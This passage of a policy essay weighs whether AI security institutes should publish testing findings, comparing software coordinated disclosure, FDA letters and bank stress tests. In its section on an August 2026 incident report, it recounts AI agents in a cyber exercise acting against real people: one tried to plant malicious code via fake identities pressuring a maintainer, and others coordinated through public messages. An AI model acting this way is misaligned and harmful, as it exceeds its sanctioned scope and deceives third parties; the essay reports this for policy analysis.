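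UK AISI's results also hint that some developers do not act on what testers find. In its latest testing for the Trends Report, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The institute attributes differences in how well systems resist jailbreaks mainly to how much effort companies put into defences and which systems they choose to give the best ones. It does not identify the developers or state what it had told them before. If they had already received reports about the same kind of attack, private reporting had not led them to fix a simple and obvious problem.

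It is reasonable to believe that private reports led to some of the improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies describe changes they made in response, and Davies separately described finding attacks, reporting them and working with the companies on fixes. But there is no basis for estimating how much of the 40-fold rise the reports caused, or for assuming that companies that have published no such account responded the same way.

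### Which figures would settle the matter?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many flaws it reported together with how many developers fixed and how many it retested. OpenAI has mentioned more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, and CAISI has given a total for its evaluations. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI director Adam Beaumont (2025) wrote that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that the institute had driven concrete mitigations. He did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

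Retests could confirm repairs for far fewer reports than developers say they have acted on. Suppose an institute sent developers 50 reports in a year and the developers said they had acted on 40, or 80 per cent. If the institute retested 25 of those fixes and 20 held, it would have confirmed repairs for 40 per cent of its reports. Five fixes would have failed, and the other 15 would be unverified.

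A useful record would include the date and severity of each report, what the developer decided and why, whether a fix came before launch, and the result of any retest. It should also note whether the developer already knew about the flaw, because a report that duplicates the company's own work adds little. For capability findings, it would also need to cover restrictions on access and warnings to other people.

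*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for private verifiers under an oversight body. The company would document its corrective actions and the reasons for them. The verifier would then retest the system and check whether the changes had caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while insights from many evaluations, such as recurring failures, would be shared anonymously.

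Companies could supply some of the missing evidence themselves. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that they should publish test results for a model both with and without its safety mitigations. Readers could then see how much the safeguards accomplish as a whole, but they would need results from immediately before and after the change prompted by a single private report to judge that report's effect. The paper also recommends that companies give detailed results to government institutes when security concerns rule out full publication.

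Annual totals would give attackers almost no help, so the usual security argument for secrecy hardly applies to them. Embarrassment to developers is a more serious obstacle to publishing them. CAISI has testing agreements with only five large American developers, and a figure for unfixed flaws would lead journalists to ask which of the five was responsible. An institute could combine several years of results to make that harder to work out, but the figures would then show less about how developers are behaving now.

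## Does the prospect of publication make developers fix faster?

The fear of embarrassment that makes companies wary of publication could also make them fix problems faster. Software security has long used coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Deadlines seem to speed up repairs of ordinary software flaws, although much of the evidence is about twenty years old or comes from a team describing its own policy. This finding applies well to bugs in the software around an AI model, less well to jailbreaks, and hardly at all to capabilities.

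### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and sets a deadline for fixing it. The researcher then keeps the flaw secret, under what is called an embargo, while the vendor writes and tests a fix. The researcher publishes the details after the vendor releases the fix, or once the deadline passes without one.

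CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports on to vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing an industry standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells vendors its publication plans beforehand and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

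CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects keeping quiet until a fix is ready. In its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, allows twice as long. Its regularly updated policy gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor does so, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. A vendor that commits to finishing within 14 days after the deadline can get an extension. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor has only seven days. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes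 the technical details and its assessment of the refusal.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade before adopting deadlines. They report that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws.

By 29 July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without an available patch. It therefore calculates that vendors fixed 95.5 per cent in time, counting fixes made during the 14-day extension. Since February 2015, when extensions became available, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298, about four-fifths, during the extension. One would expect this if vendors were working towards the deadline, but some of those later fixes may have been nearly ready anyway, because the team grants an extension only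 when a fix is on its way.

The record has no comparison group, and software companies may have become faster at repairs over those years for other reasons. Project Zero says one vendor's response became 40 per cent faster over seven years and another doubled the regularity of its security updates, but it names neither. It also believes some vendors deal with its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline. Part of the gain may come from vendors prioritising the flaws Project Zero reports, which leaves other flaws open for longer.

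Publishing an unfixed flaw might also help attackers. Project Zero argues that publication makes little difference in the short term, because a real attack usually needs several flaws and a typical report describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in.

### Announcing a report before the details

A fix protects people only once it reaches their devices. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap" between the day a supplier has a fix and the day the companies that use its software add the fix to their products. A chip maker, for example, might fix a driver weeks before phone manufacturers include the fix in an update.

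To shorten this gap, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but keeps the technical details private. A phone manufacturer that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the coming fix, and anyone can later work out how long the repair took.

Willis expected the notices to bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply no other companies, since only they can address their flaws. He accepted this because such vendors accounted for a minority of the flaws the team reported. He did not expect the notices to help attackers, who already know that any complex software contains flaws.

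The trial was still running in November 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of notices. One entry records a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list shows that a tester can put a vendor under public pressure for months without telling attackers how to exploit the flaw. It does not show whether fixes now reach users sooner.

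### Research on patching speed

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a public body should give a vendor to patch a flaw before publishing it. The vendor decides when to release the patch by weighing the cost of hurrying against the share of its customers' losses that it will have to bear. Because others bear the rest, it typically patches later than would be best for society.

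The public body can respond by shortening the protected period, the time between the report and publication. In some versions of the model, the vendor then releases its patch on the day of publication. The researchers found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, although a common objection to deadlines is that they produce rushed and faulty ones. These points do not justify publishing immediately, because attackers could use the flaw during the time that even a fast vendor needs to patch it.

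In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of software flaws, to estimate how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software.

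To illustrate that ratio, suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is private. The patch will take 100 days on average and has a 36 per cent chance of being released within 45 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, the average falls to 40 days and the chance of a patch within 45 days rises to 68 per cent.

The 2010 result concerns flaws that were already public, so it is only indirect evidence about deadlines. But a vendor that rushes to fix a flaw after publication presumably finds publication harmful, and would have reason to finish the fix earlier if it knew the date in advance.

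Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the researchers' data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The blogger suggests that the most dangerous flaws tended to be reported privately and that vendors dealt with those first. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concludes that patches took 35 per cent longer when a report was private, or 63 per cent longer in a later version.

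That conclusion looks unreliable. The post uses Cox regression, which estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient for private reports would normally mean that those patches came sooner. Either the post describes its data coding backwards or it misreads the result. The blogger also calls the regression model's quality "very poor". The post is useful mainly as a warning that simple comparisons of private and public reports can mislead, because the two groups contain different kinds of flaw.

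### When a developer would choose to fix

A simple model illustrates why publication might change a developer's decision. Suppose that the developer considers only its own costs. It fixes a flaw when

c < pL + qR

where c is the cost of the fix, p is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw, and L is the share of the resulting harm that the developer bears, in money. The chance that the finding becomes public while the flaw is still open is q, and R is what that publication would cost the developer.

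The following numbers are invented. An attack has a one in ten chance of happening and would do $50 million of harm, $10 million of it to the developer. The fix costs $3 million, and publication of the unfixed flaw would cost the developer $6 million.

If the finding is certain to stay private (q = 0), the developer leaves the flaw alone, because the fix costs $3 million and the developer's expected loss without it is $1 million. Society's expected loss is $5 million, so the fix would be worthwhile for society. If the chance of publication is one half (q = 0.5), the developer's expected loss rises to $4 million, and it fixes the flaw.

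The pressure from publication can be too weak or too strong. At q = 0.5, the developer would still refuse to spend $4.5 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm, although society would want the fix. If publication were certain, the developer would spend up to $7 million to prevent the same harm. It might then assign engineers to an embarrassing flaw when they could prevent more harm elsewhere.

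The threat also works only if fixing the flaw reduces the damage from publication. If journalists treat a repaired flaw as harshly as an open one, R is zero and the developer gains nothing by hurrying. Project Zero distinguishes the two by labelling each flaw it publishes after a missed deadline "Deadline-Exceeded".

If the threat of publication doesn't produce a fix, the tester has to publish an open flaw or abandon the deadline. Suppose publication raises the chance of an attack from one in ten to three in ten. Publishing an open flaw then adds $10 million of expected harm, while each extra fix saves $2 million, because it prevents $5 million of expected harm and costs $3 million. To do more good than harm, the deadline must therefore produce fixes for more than five in six of the flaws that developers would otherwise have left open. If Project Zero is right that publication barely helps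 attackers, a much lower success rate would be enough.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is closest for ordinary software vulnerabilities in an AI product. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were partly of this kind, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI runs the product on its own servers, so it could fix the flaws for everyone at once and had little need for the 30 days that Project Zero allows for users to install a patch. Deadlines for closed models could therefore be shorter than those for most software. OpenAI also acted this quickly without any publicly known deadline, which suggests that the threat of publication is sometimes unnecessary.

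Timing is a bigger problem. If an institute reports a flaw two weeks before launch, a 90-day deadline expires 76 days after launch, and a 45-day deadline expires 31 days after. The developer could meet either deadline and still expose users to the flaw for weeks. A deadline meant to get the flaw fixed before launch would have to depend on the launch date, which the developer controls.

A developer could block the exact jailbreak prompt in a report and declare the flaw fixed while a reworded version still worked. Software patches can fail in a similar way, and Project Zero has described several that were incomplete or introduced another flaw. But a developer and whoever reported the flaw can usually agree on what a complete software repair would look like, while for a jailbreak they would first need to agree on a standard, such as how many hours an expert should need to find a new one.

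A thorough repair, such as Anthropic's restructuring of its classifiers, may also take longer than the usual deadline. Software security has precedents for extending deadlines. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, though it had made exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

Project Zero's reassurance about attackers does not apply to the text of a jailbreak, because an attacker may need only to copy and paste it, whereas turning a typical Project Zero report into a working attack takes considerable skill. An institute can still pressure a developer without releasing the text, by publishing that a jailbreak exists and how long its experts took to find it, as UK AISI did for GPT-5.5.

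When testing finds a capability, the prospect of publication might persuade the developer to restrict access or monitor use more closely, or it might have no effect. A high score on a test of hacking skill might even attract customers who want to find vulnerabilities in their own networks. In the model above, R would then be negative, and a higher chance of publication would make the developer less inclined to act.

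Project Zero can study a released product without its maker's help, but an institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. A developer that dislikes the prospect of publication can therefore lower q by withholding the model from the institute instead of fixing the flaw. Withholding is less useful after launch because the institute can test the public version, although it would see less of the system without the developer's help.

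The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If a tester publishes it as soon as one developer has a fix, users of the other models are exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) cites flaws that transfer between providers as a reason to build shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. It also proposes a standard reporting form, and disclosure programmes at AI companies that would protect good-faith researchers from legal action. These measures would make it easier for outsiders to report a flaw, but whether it was fixed would still depend largely on the developer's incentives.

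Security organisations disagree about how widely to share a report before publication. CERT/CC shares reports with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. Google Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

Telling several companies about a shared flaw might speed up repairs. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that how long vendors took to patch a shared flaw depended both on rivals that had it and on affected companies in other markets. AI developers might likewise work faster if they knew that a competitor had received the same report. But a faster fix would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

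The Belfer Center researchers found few documented responses to published findings, but deadlines could still have an effect. A developer that learns of a finding on the day of publication cannot avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw first, but one that receives a private report with a publication date can.

### Do government testing agreements set a deadline?

It is unclear whether any government testing agreement sets a deadline for fixing a flaw or publishing a finding. Public descriptions of the 2024 American memoranda mention no deadline, but the memoranda themselves may contain one.

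The institutes show little sign of publishing on a fixed timetable. Their two joint reports of 2024 appeared at different intervals after the models launched. If CAISI's agreements do contain a publication deadline, it did not prevent publication from halting in June 2026.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that private assessors publish detailed reports at least quarterly and list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. Publishing this list regularly would give the developer a reason to act before each report, including on problems it can reduce but not eliminate.

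Since the American halt, developers have had little reason to expect CAISI to publish its findings, while UK AISI has continued to publish. If the prospect of publication speeds up repairs, the same developer should fix similar flaws faster when UK AISI reports them than when CAISI does. To test this, researchers would need the dates of reports and fixes from both institutes, and would have to allow for differences in what each institute tests.

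## What can lawmakers and buyers not do when findings stay unpublished?

Publication also matters to people who have no say over a developer's repairs but decide what the law should require, how fast to update a hospital's network, or which model to buy. A private report to the developer does not reach them. In Britain in 2026, officials and members of Parliament used several of UK AISI's published findings, mostly to press for action under existing rules. Evidence from the drug industry suggests that companies leave out much of the bad news when they publish their own results, although in theory developers with good results should publish them anyway and buyers should suspect developers that don't.

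### Officials, legislators and allied governments

Keeping a finding private affects ministers and security agencies least, because UK AISI can brief them. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript from July, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that UK AISI shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which use it to protect critical infrastructure. But if ministers ask companies to spend more on security, or ask Parliament for new powers, they cannot show them the confidential finding behind the request, so companies and MPs have to take the evidence on trust.

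To decide whether voluntary testing is enough, legislators need to know whether testers get enough time, whether developers fix what testers report, and whether any developer has launched a model without fixing a serious flaw. A committee could hear this in confidence, but its members could not then quote it in a debate or use it to explain a vote. Even a private meeting can be hard to get. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to UK AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee he chairs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The committee was then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The institute was investigating a serious incident of its own that summer, so the delay may have had nothing to do with secrecy.

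Regulators may need more than one test result to decide what to require of the firms they supervise. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* explains that a model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe enough to offer through the developer's own servers, but would be unsafe to release as an open-weight model because users could remove the refusals. A regulator that knows only that the model usually refuses cannot tell whether an open release would be dangerous.

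Narayan told the committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. If he is right, every other government must rely on the findings British and American testers share. Close allies may receive a briefing, but the rest have only what the institutes or developers publish.

### Operators, buyers, insurers and investors

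Operators of critical systems, such as power companies and hospitals, decide how quickly to install security updates and when to replace old equipment. They can learn from a capability finding that their usual schedule has become too slow, and they often cannot measure the threat themselves. On 29 May 2026, the Bank of England's governor said that British banks still could not use Anthropic's Mythos to check their own systems, six weeks after the model first caused concern (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*).

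Corporate buyers choose between models and decide how much to let them do. Most of UK AISI's early results did not name the model, so they helped more with the second decision than the first. Raconteur reported that testers made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. This average is a good reason not to trust any vendor's safeguards completely, but a hospital choosing between two models needs to know whether one fails once in 10 attempts and the other once in 200. Raconteur advised firms in regulated industries to run their own tests, which a large bank can probably afford but a small clinic cannot.

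Insurers have to set a price or refuse cover. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use an AI agent with a 1 per cent annual chance of causing a £10 million claim, and the other half use one with a 3 per cent chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the fair premiums are £100,000 and £300,000. An insurer that cannot tell the agents apart might charge everyone £200,000. Customers with the safer agent would pay double the fair price and might cancel, leaving the insurer with the riskier customers. A flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from many customers at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers among those who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist, and asks governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

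A serious finding could delay a developer's product or force the developer to restrict it, so investors who don't know about the finding may pay too much for a stake in the company. Investors may also want to check a claim that sounds too impressive. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos was, and the research group Epoch AI examined the question in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, using all the public evidence it could find. It could not have used results that only Anthropic and the government had seen.

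### What followed the Mythos Preview evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The test is a good case for studying the effects of publication because officials referred to it within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

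The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI later gave to GPT-5.5 as well. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

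Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the exercise. The caution was justified, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A power company reassured by the earlier failure would have needed to know about the later result.

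Ministers acted first, on 15 April, with an open letter to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for NCSC warnings. But UK AISI was part of Liz Kendall's department, so she would have known the result without publication. The letter also included an institute estimate, absent from the published evaluation, that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The letter is therefore good evidence that testing influenced ministers, but weaker evidence that publication did.

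The clearest documented effect of publication came six days later, when the communications regulator Ofcom sent operators of essential services a letter that cited and linked to the evaluation. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), Natalie Black told operators to assess the security risks from frontier models and take appropriate action under their existing duties, and said Ofcom would check on their progress. Operators could read the evaluation and judge whether their own networks resembled the one in the test.

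They could also reconcile Black's description of Mythos as "incrementally" more capable than earlier models with the ministers' earlier "substantially". UK AISI had found continued improvement on the separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks, so each word fits part of the evidence. Someone who had seen only the two letters would not have known this. However, Ofcom's letter imposed no new duty, and there is no public account of what the operators did after receiving it.

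The evaluation had less influence on the financial authorities' early response. While UK AISI was still testing Mythos, City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC would meet the following week to discuss the model. Insurance Journal (2026) linked the new concern about the financial system to Anthropic's launch. In May, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA issued a joint statement that told firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, manage risks from suppliers and consider whether they had appropriate insurance. The authorities mentioned no UK AISI finding and said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) called the statement "a clear supervisory signal" about how to apply existing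 rules. The authorities would probably have issued the statement even if the evaluation had stayed private.

By July the financial authorities were openly using UK AISI's work. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, answered questions from Hillier, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee. He cited the institute's published evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, and added that success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. UK Finance (2026), a trade body, reports that the Bank's July stability report also drew on UK AISI testing. Hillier could read the GPT-5.5 evaluation herself, but she could not read about each bank's defences, because Bailey treated information about individual firms as confidential and described their readiness only in aggregate.

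The evaluation did not prompt the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records the Conservative MP Oliver Dowden asking in May whether the government would change the bill in light of recent models, but his question did not itself change it. The evaluation's documented effects are therefore a letter from a regulator and perhaps one from a minister, neither of which created a new obligation.

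### The August 2026 report and the debate on statutory testing

The next major disclosure concerned UK AISI's own testing. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. They found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, had acted against real people and organisations while trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and it identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

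In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

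UK AISI tested these models in a different form from the one customers would have encountered. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. UK AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. It said it published the report so others could learn from it.

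Britain has been debating compulsory testing since at least mid-2025, when an MP asked about it and the minister Feryal Clark promised AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a dangerous launch. The minister responding said that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks, and later added that the institute published its findings so that others could address them.

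Charlie Maynard MP used similar evidence in the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July, pointing out that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. Narayan defended the voluntary system, saying it had secured access that no other country outside America had, but did not rule out putting testing "on a footing of statute at some point".

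The August report entered the debate mainly through the press. On 6 August, eWeek wrote in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) that the debate had "gained urgency" after UK AISI's disclosure. But the article relied on a remark that Narayan, the minister, made on 8 July, more than two weeks before the agents misbehaved. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she referred to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July but did not mention UK AISI's report. The report may have strengthened her concern, but the documented influence on members of Parliament came from the more routine findings about safeguards and testing time.

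### Why good developers might publish anyway

A developer with good results has a reason to publish them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show how this incentive could lead almost every seller to disclose, because buyers treat silence as bad news. The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, sellers cannot lie about the evidence, and buyers know the sellers have it.

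Suppose three AI models, A, B and C, have been through a government test. Buyers who knew the results would pay £90 a month for A, £60 for B and £30 for C. If no developer publishes, buyers cannot tell the models apart and will pay the average, £60, for any of them. A's developer then publishes its result and charges £90. Buyers now know that a model without a published result is either B or C, so they will pay only £45 for one. B's developer then publishes too and charges £60. C now sells for £30 whether or not its developer publishes. If markets worked like this, the institutes would not need to publish.

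The argument fails when buyers do not know whether a test took place, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose the market contains equal numbers of models like A, B and C, and the institute has tested half of each kind without saying which. Developers with A or B results publish them, so the models without published results are the untested ones, worth £60 on average, and the tested Cs, worth £30. There are three untested models for every tested C, so buyers will pay (3 × £60 + £30) ÷ 4 = £52.50 for any of these models. The developer of a tested C earns £22.50 a month more than it would if buyers knew the result.

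CAISI has announced that it has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it hasn't named most of the models. A buyer who finds no CAISI result for a model therefore can't tell whether CAISI tested it or, if so, whether the findings were good or bad. A list of tested models, even without findings, would help, provided that developers were free to publish their own results.

The argument also fails when a developer can choose what to quote. Suppose the test covers three subjects, and C's results would be worth £10, £20 and £60 to a buyer, for the same average of £30. A developer that quotes only the last result makes C look as good as B. Buyers who know there were three subjects can treat the missing two as bad news, but other buyers will be misled. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* gives examples of selective or vague reporting from companies' own tests.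 Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused requests more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rates. Meta summed up its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Developers can be just as selective or vague when they summarise a government's findings.

Buyers may be too trusting even when they know that a seller is hiding something. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people with private information disclosed good news and withheld worse news, and that many recipients were not suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

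An outside certifier may not solve the problem. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a monopoly certifier that charges sellers a fee and decides in advance how much to reveal. The certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and in the simplest case it reveals only that the seller took part.

In the example of the three models, the certifier earns more by publishing less. Suppose buyers assume any uncertified model is C and pay £30 for it. If the certifier publishes full results, certification is worth £60 to A's developer, £30 to B's and nothing to C's. The certifier can charge A alone £60 or charge A and B £30 each, earning £60 either way. If it publishes only the word "tested", all three developers can take part, and buyers will pay the average of £60 for each model. Certification is then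 worth £30 to each developer, and the certifier earns £90. In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

UK AISI and CAISI do not charge developers, but they need developers' consent, so access to models plays the role that fees play for a paid certifier. An institute that wants to test as many models as possible can attract weak developers as well as strong ones by revealing only that a test took place. This is only a loose comparison, because the institutes also exist to reduce harm, but it is a reason to be wary of measuring their success by the number of evaluations they complete.

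### Drug companies and the FDA's letters

Drug regulation makes it possible to check what companies leave out. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. For many years the agency generally kept these letters confidential, so the public relied on the company's announcement.

In *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors* (*BMJ*, 2015), Peter Lurie, Harinder Chahal, Daniel Sigelman and three other FDA researchers compared 61 FDA letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about the drugs' deficiencies, and the press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14 per cent. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 they issued one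 that matched none of the FDA's statements.

Some omissions were probably harmless, since few investors or patients want a full list of manufacturing problems, but others were serious. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies disclosed the request in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned it. Companies left out most of the bad news even though investors often know roughly when to expect an FDA decision, and so had more reason to be suspicious of silence than most buyers of AI models do.

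The FDA changed its practice in July 2025, when it published more than 200 past letters, citing the 2015 study as a reason. In September it released 89 more and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets removed. The change shows that a government body can publish adverse findings about named products while protecting some commercial information. But drug companies cannot avoid the FDA in response, because they need its approval to sell new drugs in the United States, whereas AI developers can still refuse to give an institute early access.

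### Bank stress tests and the case against full disclosure

Bank stress tests estimate how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups and published the results by name. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined share prices around the announcement and found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. This suggests that a bare pass or fail would have told them little.

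Publishing bank stress test results could have discouraged analysts from doing their own research. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner looked for this effect in later tests and found no evidence of it. They also found that the results moved share prices and trading volumes, apparently more so for riskier banks.

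A badly designed test can still mislead people. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

There is also a serious theoretical case for revealing less. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner argue that full disclosure can destroy a useful kind of insurance between banks. Suppose three banks each need to raise £100 million by selling their assets, which are worth £130 million, £110 million and £75 million respectively. If nobody knows which bank holds which assets, each can sell for the average, £105 million, and all three survive. If the regulator publishes the values, the weakest bank fails.

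In a crisis, partial disclosure may be best. If the three banks' assets are worth only £130 million, £90 million and £50 million and the regulator discloses nothing, investors will pay the average of £90 million for each, and all three banks will fail. Full disclosure saves only the strongest. But if the regulator says only that the top two passed, investors will pay the average of £110 million for each, and both will survive.

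The argument for keeping a bank's weaknesses secret applies poorly to findings about what a model can do. A bank may fail because investors learn that it is weak, but a hospital is no safer for not knowing that a model can attack its network, since attackers can find out by trying the model. The argument for secrecy is stronger for the details of a working jailbreak, because publishing them can itself cause harm.

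Another objection does apply to AI testing. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), Goldstein and Haresh Sapra warn that banks may make poor investments to look good in a published test. An AI developer might likewise train its model to do well on tests it knows an institute will publish. The institute can reduce this risk by publishing scores while keeping the test questions secret.

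### Private briefings and misread results

Supporters of private remediation can reply that findings already inform policy without publication. UK AISI tested Mythos and Fable before launch, and in the Lords debate of June 2026 the minister said that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The advice was mostly to take basic precautions, which do not depend on the model's exact score, so an operator who followed it would be safer without reading an evaluation.

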